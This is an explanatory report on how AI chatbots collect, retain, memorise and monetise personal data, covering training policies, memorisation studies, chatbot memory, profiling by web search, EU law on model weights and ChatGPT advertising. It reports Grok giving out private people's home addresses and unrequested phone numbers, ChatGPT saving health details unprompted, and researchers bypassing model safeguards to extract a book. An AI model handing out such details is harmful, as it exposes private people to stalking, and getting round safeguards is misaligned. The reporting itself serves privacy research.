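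Since December 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with Meta AI to personalise content and ads, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) found that US users could not opt out. By August 2026, Meta had begun to release Incognito Chat, a mode in which its servers process a question only to answer it and store nothing, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. The mode protects only the conversations that people remember to start in it. If it works as described, it offers more privacy than a temporary chat in ChatGPT, a copy of which OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days.

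The table below gives the most recent rules for consumer accounts. The rows for Gemini, Copilot and Nova, and most of the row for Meta AI, come from King and colleagues and may be out of date.

| Service | Does the company train on chats or searches? | Can users opt out? | How long does it keep them? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, including images and files | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Late 2026 |
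| Claude | Yes | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; de-identified copies for up to 5 years if the user allows training | Late 2026 |
| Google Search services | Yes, including uploaded media, if history is on | Yes; since 30 November without losing history | For a period the user chooses | November 2026 |
| Gemini | Yes | By using temporary chats; the study is inconsistent on a general opt-out | 18 months by default; 3 years after human review | May 2025 |
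| Meta AI | Yes | The study found no clear way | As long as Meta needs them; Incognito chats not stored | May 2025; Incognito Chat, August 2026 |
| Copilot | Yes, except uploaded files and teenagers' chats | Yes | Not indefinitely, according to the study's table | May 2025 |
| Nova | Probably | The study found no way | Some indefinitely | May 2025 |

### Why business customers get different terms

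These defaults do not apply to most business customers. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from software that other companies build on its models, unless the organisation chooses to share it. Anthropic's 2025 change likewise excluded customers on its commercial terms. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system in which consumers must ask for the privacy that businesses get by default.

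Whether a user gets the better terms depends on the type of contract, not on payment alone. Anthropic asks paying Claude Pro and Max subscribers whether it may train on their chats, just as it asks free users. A nurse who asks about a patient's symptoms through the hospital's ChatGPT workspace gets the business default, while the same question from a personal account on the nurse's phone may become training data. Businesses probably get better terms because they have trade secrets to protect and lawyers to negotiate for them. These commercial reasons do not show that consumers' chats are less sensitive.

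Even business customers cannot always avoid retention. Some had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their prompts or answers. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention when these customers use the company's most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. This argument is plausible, since one way to defeat a model's safeguards is to send hundreds of slight variations of the same request. The company says that its staff cannot read the retained data by default and that it logs every exception. Customers who want nothing kept must now accept the rule or use a weaker model.

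### How chats differ from tracking data

A platform learns about people largely by recording what they do, such as which links they click, how long they watch a video and where their phone is, and then inferring their interests from the pattern. Chatbot users mostly supply the information themselves, often with an explanation. In an example from King and colleagues, a record might show that someone has HIV, but in a chat the person might also explain how they caught it.

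Tracking data and chats are each more intrusive in some ways. Tracking is continuous and effortless for the person, so it can reveal habits that nobody would think to mention, such as being awake at 3 a.m. most nights. A chat covers only what the user brings up, but it can include motives, fears and plans that a list of clicks would not show. People may also reveal more as a conversation goes on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Axios that the more information a system has about someone, the more naturally it can ask for further private details.

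People who give a chatbot information for one purpose have not agreed to every other use of it. A man who asks for advice on how to tell his wife that he has lost his job has not agreed to let contractors read his message. His wife, whom the message mentions, has not agreed to any use of it.

The distinction between volunteered and observed data is also becoming less useful for sorting companies. Computer History, which the user has to turn on, gives ChatGPT a record of observed behaviour. Microsoft told users in 2025 that it trained AI on data from Bing, MSN, Copilot and people's interactions with ads. Google's search history contains typed questions and information from the sites people visit.

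### Separate consent for training and profiling

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a gambling debt. If the developer trains on the chat, the text joins an enormous amount of other material and slightly changes the weights of a model that everyone uses, in order to make the model better at similar conversations. If the developer instead builds a profile of the user, which requires no training, it stores the debt with the account and can use it next month when the user asks about holidays or the developer chooses an ad.

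The two uses call for different safeguards. Removing the user's name before training is a sensible precaution, since training doesn't depend on whose debt it was. A profile is useful only because it stays attached to the person, so a promise to de-identify training data gives no protection against profiling. Deletion also differs, because a company can erase a stored fact about someone, but Anthropic acknowledges in its rules that a chat's contribution to a finished model stays there.

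A person could reasonably accept one use and refuse the other. Someone with a long illness might want a chatbot to remember their medication but object to training on their medical history. Another user might agree to help improve the model as long as the company keeps no record of their worries. Users can't express either preference with a single "yes", so companies need to ask about each use separately.

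OpenAI already partly separates training from memory. Its settings for each are in different menus, and a personalised temporary chat can use existing memories without being used for training. Google separated saved history from personalised recommendations in 2026, but for several months it still tied training to saved history. During that time, people who wanted to find an old search again had to let Google train on their searches, so their choice to save history was weak evidence that they agreed to the training.

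One argument against asking users more questions is that people tire of consent screens and click through them, as many Europeans do with cookie notices. Microsoft also argues that training on a wide range of real conversations helps its models serve different languages and regions, and an opt-in system might lose some of that variety. King and colleagues still want training to be opt-in, and they criticise OpenAI's setting label, "Improve the model for everyone", for making people feel guilty about refusing. Microsoft's point has some weight, because a model trained only on enthusiasts' chats could well serve other people worse. But it is an argument for training, and it doesn't justify making profiling part of the same choice.

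### What a privacy policy can prove

A privacy policy is good evidence of what a company has told its users and reserved the right to do, but weaker evidence of what it does. When a policy states that a developer "may" train on uploaded images, the developer might use all of them, a small sample or none. King and colleagues conclude that companies are training on chats unless they explicitly deny it. The policies' wording doesn't establish this, though it is a sensible assumption for a cautious user.

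A firm promise is more useful than a "may" because regulators can hold the company to it, but outside events can override it. In 2025 a court order in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI required the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted under its 30-day rule, until the order ended on 26 September. The policy already had an exception for legal duties, though few users could have guessed how many chats it might cover. Users can also misread what they are deleting, since deleting a chat leaves behind any file from it that ChatGPT saved separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

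Outsiders can check some practices directly. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compared the privacy policies of 20 chatbots with the data their websites sent to other companies. Eight policies described types of recipients but didn't name the companies the researchers saw receiving data. The policies of three smaller services, Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark, named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, an analytics tool that was receiving the readable text of conversations. Claude's policy, by contrast, listed a broad set of the outside companies present on its site and the types of data they receive.

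This method works because the data leaves through the user's own browser, where researchers can see it. It cannot show what happens on a developer's servers, such as whether a deleted chat was erased or whether an opted-out chat was kept out of training. It did show that companies' notices for private or temporary chats do not mention tracking. The notices mostly cover retention, training and personalisation, so a user who reads one will not learn whether another company's code is running on the page.

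## What a model stores compared with a personal profile

A data broker's file on someone is usually a row in a database. The row has a key, like a name, an email address or an advertising ID, and columns for details such as home address, income bracket and likely illnesses. The broker can use the key to look up the person's row, then sell it, correct one column or erase it.

A language model stores what it learns in billions of weights rather than in rows of data. In training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights very slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. No weight belongs to a particular person, and the finished model has no record of which page changed which weights. The model can still pick up facts about people. If it can complete "The capital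 of France is", it holds that fact in some form, and it can hold someone's phone number in the same way.

### How much fits into the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation as compression. A program that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, because it only needs to store the surprises. If a trained model can shorten a passage further than a reference model trained on much broader data, the difference is what the trained model has memorised:

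memorised bits = H(x | reference model) − H(x | reference model and trained model)

Here H is the length of the shortest encoding of the passage x. The subtraction matters because a model can give a correct answer without having memorised it. A model that can do arithmetic will give the value of 2 to the power of 100 whether or not that calculation was in its training data.

To measure how much a model can memorise, the researchers trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one weight).

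At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 60 terabytes of plain text, almost 17,000 times what the weights can hold. Morris and colleagues put the dataset at only about 7 terabytes on disk, which would lower the ratio to about 1,900. Spread evenly over the training data, the capacity is one bit for every 520 tokens, or about a page of text, whereas a ten-digit phone number takes 33 bits.

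Other measurements of capacity differ. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on another family of models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for earlier research. The models in the capacity tests by Morris and colleagues had at most 20 million parameters, 1/400 as many as the model in the calculation above. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights could hold only a tiny fraction of the training text.

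This average doesn't protect any particular person. The same 28.8 billion bits could hold more than 800 million phone numbers if the model stored nothing else, and models do not divide their capacity evenly. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on real text, the passages with the rarest words took up the most capacity. The dataset was mostly English, yet the model could reproduce one entire Japanese passage from its first token. The researchers had removed duplicates, so repetition could not explain this. They did not test personal details, but an unusual surname or a string of digits is also rare text.

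### What researchers have recovered from models

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from OpenAI's early GPT-2 model, some of which contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT. These studies showed that models can leak personal data, but not how likely they are to leak any one person's details.

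In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured how often models repeat personal details they were trained on. They collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models, and gave the models the text that came just before each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of them exactly, or about 66, and the 160-million-parameter model completed 2.7%.

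Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that tests of this kind overstate memorisation. If the prompt gives a person's name and employer, a model can often guess their work email address from the usual pattern. They ran a similar test in 32 languages, and their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In most of these cases, the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Without such hints, the rate fell almost to zero.

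The two studies used different models and samples, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The objection by Luo and colleagues may well explain some of the email addresses that Pythia completed, but it is less convincing for IP addresses, which can't be guessed from a person's name.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled how often a detail appeared in the training data, which neither of those studies did. They wrote biographies of invented people, each with nine attributes such as birthday, university and email address, and planted them in the training data up to 256 times. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, supplied missing details with close to 100% accuracy for biographies that appeared 16 times, if the prompt contained most of the other facts. It was much less accurate when given only the name, and it memorised some of a person's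 attributes but not others.

Memorisation was weaker when the researchers put the same biographies into a training set five times larger. In smaller models, memorisation of biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. Frontier developers train on far more text, which dilutes each page further, but larger models also memorise after fewer repetitions, so the net effect in a product like ChatGPT is hard to determine. A local politician whose address is on hundreds of pages is at greater risk than an amateur runner whose name appears in one list of race results.

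Models can memorize much of a famous book because its text is repeated often in their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They obtained 95.8% of it nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards first for Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. Few private people are written about as often as Harry Potter, so these results are weak evidence of how much ordinary personal data a model stores. They do show that weights can hold specific text as well as general patterns.

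A broker's customer would still find a model a poor substitute for a database. When Luo and colleagues simply asked for lists of personal email addresses or phone numbers, very few of the answers were real entries from the training data. The customer would need another source to tell the real entries from the invented ones.

### Chatbot memory

A chatbot product can resemble a broker's file even if the model has memorised nothing in its weights. The closest match is chatbot memory, a list of facts that the company stores with a user's account and adds to later conversations.

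Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this list in ChatGPT in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the US, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it, including 2,050 saved memories. For 96% of the memories, the researchers found no request to remember anything in the user's message, so ChatGPT had apparently saved the fact unprompted. They searched for requests using words such as "remember" and "store", and may have missed some, especially in other languages.

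The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify the memories. It found that 28% contained personal data as defined by the GDPR (the EU's general data protection law), and that 35% of participants had health information saved. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. GPT-4o's classifications matched those of human reviewers only 74% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. About half of the memories also described the user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure about major career decisions.

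The researchers judged that 84% of memories followed directly from what the user had said, but even an accurate note can mislead later. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recorded passing symptoms that users had asked about as lasting conditions, in one case noting that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". It also saved a note that someone was having outpatient treatment for opioid addiction.

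Such a list is a personal profile in the ordinary sense. Unlike most people in a broker's files, ChatGPT users can read it and delete entries, and OpenAI does not offer the list for sale.

### Searching for a named person

Many chatbots can also search the web, which lets them assemble facts about someone who has never used them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built a program to test this on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. It worked in rounds:

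1. The program started with the person's name and institution, and a language model wrote search queries.
2. It discarded irrelevant results, opened the promising pages and extracted facts from the text and photos.
3. It added new facts to the profile, corrected old ones and used the gaps to plan the next searches.

People then checked each fact. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. With GPT-4o, it found about 70 in roughly five minutes, 92% of them correct. Human experts found 15 in 18 minutes, all of them correct. The researchers estimated that the automated search cost under $3 a person.

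Chen and colleagues also asked five models about the same people without giving them web access. Four of the models got no facts right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 7% right. Some mostly refused to answer, but DeepSeek V3 answered every question and got them all wrong. So almost everything in the profiles came from the web, not the models' weights. The researchers chose academics because so much about them is public, and a search for a plumber would probably find less.

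Private people are easier to find when a data broker has already collected their details. In December 2025, Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* on a test that gave xAI's chatbot, Grok, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned the correct current home address for ten of them and an outdated one for seven, often adding unrequested phone numbers and relatives' names. Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots* that in Dupré's screenshots, Grok credited at least some of the addresses to a data broker, which sells the information that Grok gave out for free.

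ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests from Dupré. They and Meta AI also refused Sherman at first, but Gemini named several people-search sites when he asked where else he could find a home address. Refusals are also unreliable. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter describes getting his own address and phone number from the chatbot, though both were out of date.

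### Guessing traits from writing

A language model can also infer things that a person never stated and no database contains. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", mentions crowds before the sunset prayer and recalls watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. A reader who knows the Gulf could infer that the writer is in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old. A model can do the same for thousands of posts at very little cost.

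In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer traits such as location, age, sex and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the label assigned by human readers about 85% of the time. The users themselves had not confirmed these labels.

Models may guess less accurately when a writer does not fit the usual pattern. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on three texts by writers of known age, chosen because their style did not match what people expect of that age. The models misjudged the writers' ages and were overconfident. Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but a confident wrong guess about a teenager's formal letter could do harm, for instance by leading a service to treat a child as an adult.

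According to *Beyond PII* (2025), tools that warn people before they send personal details help with explicit ones, such as a city's name, but often miss indirect clues, such as a landmark found in only one city. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a method that goes beyond guessing traits, using models to extract clues from a pseudonymous account, search millions of candidate profiles and judge which one belongs to the same person.

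Data brokers make inferences too, as when they put a phone's owner in an audience segment for cancer patients. A broker normally stores the inference to sell it. A chatbot can make an inference to answer a single question and keep no record of it, unless the answer goes into the chat history or a memory.

### One deletion request in four places

Suppose a woman who has left a violent partner wants her new address erased. A people-search broker has it. She also gave it to ChatGPT when she asked for help with a letter to her landlord, and ChatGPT saved it as a memory. A residents' association published it on a web page, which a crawler copied for model training.

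The broker can find her row by name and delete it. In California, the state's deletion platform will send her request to every registered broker. But customers who have already bought the row keep their copies, and the broker could collect the address again from public records if it doesn't keep a list of people to leave out.

She can easily delete the chat, which OpenAI then erases after the usual retention period. But OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the conversations they came from, so she must also find and delete the entry in the memory settings, or turn memory off.

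The weights have no entry to delete. The developer could retrain the model without the web page, which would work but cost far too much to do for each request. It could add a filter that blocks the address in answers, but this wouldn't change the weights. Or it could try machine unlearning, which means adjusting a finished model so that it no longer produces particular information.

Before a model can unlearn personal data, the developer has to find out what it has memorised, a problem that does not arise with a database. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that existing unlearning methods assume the developer already knows what the model has to forget. Staufer's test phrases a fact about a person in several ways and checks whether the model assigns the true version a higher probability than false alternatives. Across 200 people and 15 models, memorisation increased with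 the person's presence on the web and with the size of the model. Such a test could show a developer whether there was anything to remove, but it might well find nothing for an address that appeared on one page.

Suppressing one sentence isn't enough either. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on differently worded versions of a biography could supply the person's details in response to new questions. Unlearning would have to remove the fact in every wording without damaging the model's information about other people. Regulators can order a company to destroy a whole model, but as a penalty for wrongdoing, not as a way to handle individual requests. If the developer has released the weights for download, it can't recall other people's copies.

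The model's weights probably matter least for this woman's safety, because a chatbot with web search could find the residents' page or the broker's listing even if the model had never seen either in training.

### The dispute over personal data in weights

European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, so it matters whether a model's weights contain any. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that they contain none. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, so the model stores no information about an identifiable person. It considered attacks that extract training data generally too laborious to change this conclusion. On this view, people have rights of access, correction and erasure over what they type into a chatbot and what it produces, but not over the model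 itself. The authority also held that unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view that December. Its Opinion 28/2024 concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, either directly or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A developer can support a claim of anonymity with evidence of how it filtered the data, trained the model and tested it against extraction. If the model is not anonymous, unlawful training may make its later use unlawful too.

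The Board's approach fits the evidence better. Hamburg is right that weights are not a list of people, but someone may still be able to get personal data out of them, just as a program can unpack a compressed file that is otherwise unreadable. The experiments also show that memorisation varies greatly with repetition and model size, which is a good reason to examine each model. The weakness of the Board's test is that it relies heavily on developers' own evidence. Morris and colleagues calculate that most modern models train on too much data for a standard test to tell whether an average passage was in the training set, so people who suspect that a model contains their data may be unable to show it.

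Courts have since considered what weights contain, mostly in copyright cases. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image model was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it did not store them. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, finding that song lyrics memorised in a model can be infringing copies. OpenAI appealed. Neither judgment decides what counts as personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's claim that a model keeps only abstract relationships.

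In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data (records in which codes replace names) can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder could reasonably identify the people concerned. A company that downloads a model might argue that it cannot identify anyone from the weights. That argument fails if the model outputs a person's memorised phone number when someone types in that person's name.

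## Advertising in chatbots and what advertisers receive

In 2026 OpenAI started selling advertising, which made it more like Facebook or Google Search than it had been before. The business grew quickly. Within six weeks of the launch it was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and more than 600 advertisers had joined, according to PPC Land (2026). The rules changed along the way, so any description of them needs a date:

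- **16 January:** OpenAI announced the test. Two days earlier, Google had said that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) noted.
- **9 February:** The first ads appeared in the US, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans.
- **Late April:** OpenAI extended the ads to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. On 30 April it revised its US privacy policy.
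- **August:** By 11 August, ads had reached the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to an update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 European countries.
- **21 October:** The total reached 89 countries, according to Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, a comparison of the main chatbots.

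### How ChatGPT selects an ad

People on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan see ads, but those on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans or on business and education accounts do not. Free users can opt out of ads, but then get fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, explains most of the selection process, and trade publications and researchers have added some detail:

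1. OpenAI's system checks whether the chat can carry an ad. It excludes Temporary Chats, accounts it believes belong to under-18s, and chats near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics.
2. A custom language model reads several turns of the conversation to work out what the user wants, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.
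3. The system compares the conversation with each ad's text and landing page, the advertiser's targeting choices, and hints from the advertiser about which conversations would suit the ad.
4. The eligible ads compete in an auction that weighs relevance as well as price. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes it as a second-price auction, in which the winner pays a price set by the runner-up's bid rather than its own.
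5. The winning ad appears in a labelled box below the answer.

OpenAI selects the ads on its own systems, so the conversation stays there, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*. This differs from real-time bidding, which broadcasts data about the viewer.

The information OpenAI's system uses to choose ads depends on the user's settings. With personalisation off, it uses the current chat, the user's general location and their language. With personalisation on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Someone who asks about a weekend in Vienna might see a hotel ad under either setting, but with personalisation on, the ad could be for a family hotel because she mentioned her two children in a chat in March. Zoltan reports that personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it.

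Ad personalisation is not yet available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the ads come from the current conversation and not from past chats or memories. This is true in those countries, but not for an American who has left personalisation on.

Even contextual advertising is more personal in a chatbot than on a news site. A news site matches an ad only to the topic of an article, such as divorce, while a ChatGPT user may have explained that she is leaving her husband, has £4,000 in savings and needs a flat by June.

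The rule on sensitive topics has become more specific since the launch. In February, OpenAI excluded ads from chats near "health". The help page now refers to "personal health", and some health and financial companies can advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria. The cancer patient who asks about a drug's side effects should still see no ad below the answer, if OpenAI's system recognises the topic. But OpenAI does not say on the help page whether that chat could influence an ad shown later, beside a conversation about travel. OpenAI says in its privacy policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, which suggests that the chat should not influence later ads.

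### What the advertiser learns

According to OpenAI, advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. They do not get chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. The one exception is that an advertiser sees any messages a user chooses to send it through an ad.

Clicking an ad reveals a little more than this list suggests. The user leaves ChatGPT for the advertiser's site, which can see their IP address, as any website can, and the link marks the visit as coming from a ChatGPT ad. If a law firm directs a campaign at conversations about divorce, it can reasonably guess what each visitor from that campaign was discussing. If the visitor then fills in a contact form, the firm can attach a name to the guess. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, forbids advertisers to use the company's reports or related data to identify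 its users or infer information about them. This ban is contractual, and OpenAI can't easily see what an advertiser does with its own website's records.

Since about 17 June, according to Digital Applied (2026), advertisers have also been able to upload lists of their own customers. *OpenAI Ads Setup & Conversion Tracking* explains that a campaign can then target only the people on the list or exclude them. For example, a shoe shop could exclude existing customers to avoid paying to advertise to them. OpenAI bars lists from data brokers and does not let outside services add third-party data to advertisers' lists, but it relies on advertisers' assurances about where the data came from. At launch, OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting. The November terms allow it to reject or limit an audience but set no minimum audience size.

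### Purchase data and the OpenAI pixel

Advertisers want to know whether their ads lead to sales, and OpenAI can't tell from a click alone. It therefore offers them a pixel, a piece of tracking code for their own websites. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes how it works. Suppose a user clicks an ad for running shoes:

1. ChatGPT adds a click reference to the address of the shop's page, and the pixel saves it in a cookie on the shop's site.
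2. When the user buys the shoes, the pixel reports the purchase to OpenAI along with the reference.
3. OpenAI matches the purchase to the click and adds one sale to the campaign's total.
4. If the reference is missing, the pixel can look for contact details in forms on the page. It hashes them, which turns an email address into a fixed string of characters, and sends the result to OpenAI for matching.

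Hashing prevents OpenAI from receiving the raw email address through this feature, but it doesn't make the person anonymous to OpenAI. Matching works because the same address always produces the same string, so a company can hash the addresses it already holds and compare the results.

The pixel can also send data about people who never clicked an ad, some of whom may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages advertisers to install it on all relevant pages and to send every event they may lawfully share, "not just the events with a click reference". OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* define this data as covering identifiers and people's actions, including purchases, on websites, in apps and in stores.

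OpenAI has considerable freedom to use the data it receives. Under its data terms, which applied from 19 August (OpenAI, 2026), it is an "independent Data Controller" for most of this data. This means it decides how to use the data within the law and its own terms, which allow it to use the data to develop and improve its products. It has a narrower role, acting on the advertiser's instructions, when it matches uploaded customer lists, or when the advertiser flags that a person has opted out and that person lives in Europe or in a US state with a general privacy law.

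Advertisers must not send OpenAI health data or other sensitive information, but they do not always comply. PrivacyAffairs tested US telehealth websites in 2026 and found that the pixel on one of them sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, yet it received a sign of a health concern from another company's website. The telehealth company may be mainly at fault because it installed the code, but OpenAI supplied a pixel that sends such data unless somebody configures it carefully.

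### OpenAI's own advertising on other sites

OpenAI is also an advertiser, and it sends data to other companies to target its own ads, such as an ad for the Pro plan shown to a ChatGPT user on Instagram. It gives social networks and large advertising platforms the cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed contact details described earlier, along with some basic facts, such as whether someone has signed up for the free plan or visited a page about a particular product. It does not send them conversations or uploaded files.

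Under its policy change, OpenAI shares user data with companies from which it buys advertising. The change did not provide for a shoe company that advertises in ChatGPT, for example, to receive data about the people who see its ads. Press reports often confuse the two. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* reported that OpenAI had "begun sharing user data with marketers" and treated this as part of its effort to sell advertising. A reader might conclude that companies advertising in ChatGPT now receive user data.

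| | Other companies' ads in ChatGPT | OpenAI's ads on other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the ad | The advertiser | OpenAI |
| Main flow of personal data | From advertisers to OpenAI | From OpenAI to social networks and advertising platforms |
| What it includes | Site visits, purchases, hashed contact details, customer lists | Cookie IDs, IP addresses, hashed contact details, sign-ups, visits to product pages |
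| What goes the other way | Totals for views, clicks and sales | Not described on OpenAI's help page |
| User's setting | Ads controls | Marketing Privacy, under Data Controls |

The two settings are independent, so a user who wants to turn off ad personalisation and opt out of the marketing data has to change both. OpenAI does not present either setting as a way to stop the pixel, which runs on the advertiser's site, so users have to opt out of it there.

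WIRED found the marketing setting switched on by default for two free accounts but not for paying users, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. Two accounts are a small sample, but OpenAI had announced the sharing in an email dated 30 April, and it describes the setting as an opt-out.

### "We never sell your data"

WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* compares the old and new versions of OpenAI's privacy policy. In the old version, OpenAI stated that it neither sold personal data nor shared it for advertising across different services, and that "we do not process Personal Data for 'targeted advertising' purposes". In the new version, OpenAI still denies selling personal data but has replaced the rest with a statement that it may share limited data with marketing partners. It also acknowledges that some state laws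 call this targeted advertising or sharing.

OpenAI made a quieter change in September to its policy on information from advertisers. In the spring version, it wrote that it "may receive" this information, and the only example it gave of a use was measuring and improving ads. In the version of 10 September, it wrote "We receive" and allowed itself to use the information "for purposes described in this Policy", which include personalising ads and developing new features. It also added people's ad history and interests to the data it collects on Free and Go users. The spring wording did not rule out using shoppers' purchases to personalise ads, but the September wording permits it more plainly, though this does not prove that OpenAI does it.

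California's definitions help to test the promise. A company sells personal data if it discloses the data in return for money or something else of value, and shares it if it discloses it for advertising based on people's activity across different services. The answer differs for each transfer:

- A shoe company pays OpenAI for an ad and receives totals. It gets no personal data, so OpenAI has neither sold nor shared any.
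- The shoe company's site sends a customer's purchase to OpenAI. OpenAI is the recipient here, and the question of sale or sharing arises for the shop. OpenAI's terms make the shop responsible for telling its customers and respecting their opt-outs.
- OpenAI sends a user's hashed email address to a social network so that it can advertise there. OpenAI accepts that this is sharing. Someone could argue that it is also a sale, because better-targeted advertising is worth something, but OpenAI pays the network rather than the other way round, and California's category of sharing fits the case more closely.

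So "we never sell your data" is legally defensible, but it is a poor guide to whether data leaves the company. Most readers would not expect a social network to receive an identifier made from their email address. A clearer promise would name what OpenAI sends and to whom, as its help page on marketing partly does. In an assessment of the revised terms, ConductAtlas notes that a company that shares data in California must offer an opt-out link and respect Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that refuses the sale and sharing of data. OpenAI says it accepts the signal.

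PPC Land asked whether receiving purchase data might count as data brokerage. It would not under the definition used here, because a broker also sells the data it collects, and OpenAI's policies do not provide for selling this data. Platforms such as Facebook are a closer comparison because they also collect purchase data from advertisers' sites and use it to improve the ads they sell.

### Other developers' policies

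Zoltan checked the companies' own help and news pages on 6 December 2026 and found several different arrangements.

| Service | Ads | What can influence them | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | None in the chat; chats influence ads on Facebook and Instagram | Typed and spoken chats, except on topics Meta lists as sensitive | None |
| Microsoft Copilot | In the chat, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | Current chat; if personalised, also chat history, memories and other Microsoft data | Can turn personalisation off |
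| Google Search's AI answers | In and around the answer; inside it only in English, in 12 countries | The search; if personalised, the user's Google ad profile | Can turn personalisation off |
| Gemini app | None | By default, Google does not use chats for ads | Can avoid connecting chats to Google's AI search |
| Claude | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Unlike OpenAI, Meta uses chatbot conversations to target ads in its other apps. A person who discusses hiking boots with Meta AI sees no ad in the chat but may see one on Instagram that evening. The link between the conversation and the ad is harder to notice because they appear in different apps. Meta exempts conversations about topics such as health, political views and sexual orientation, but it is unclear how the company will enforce this, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative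 AI* (2026). A question about prenatal vitamins, for instance, could be about shopping or health.

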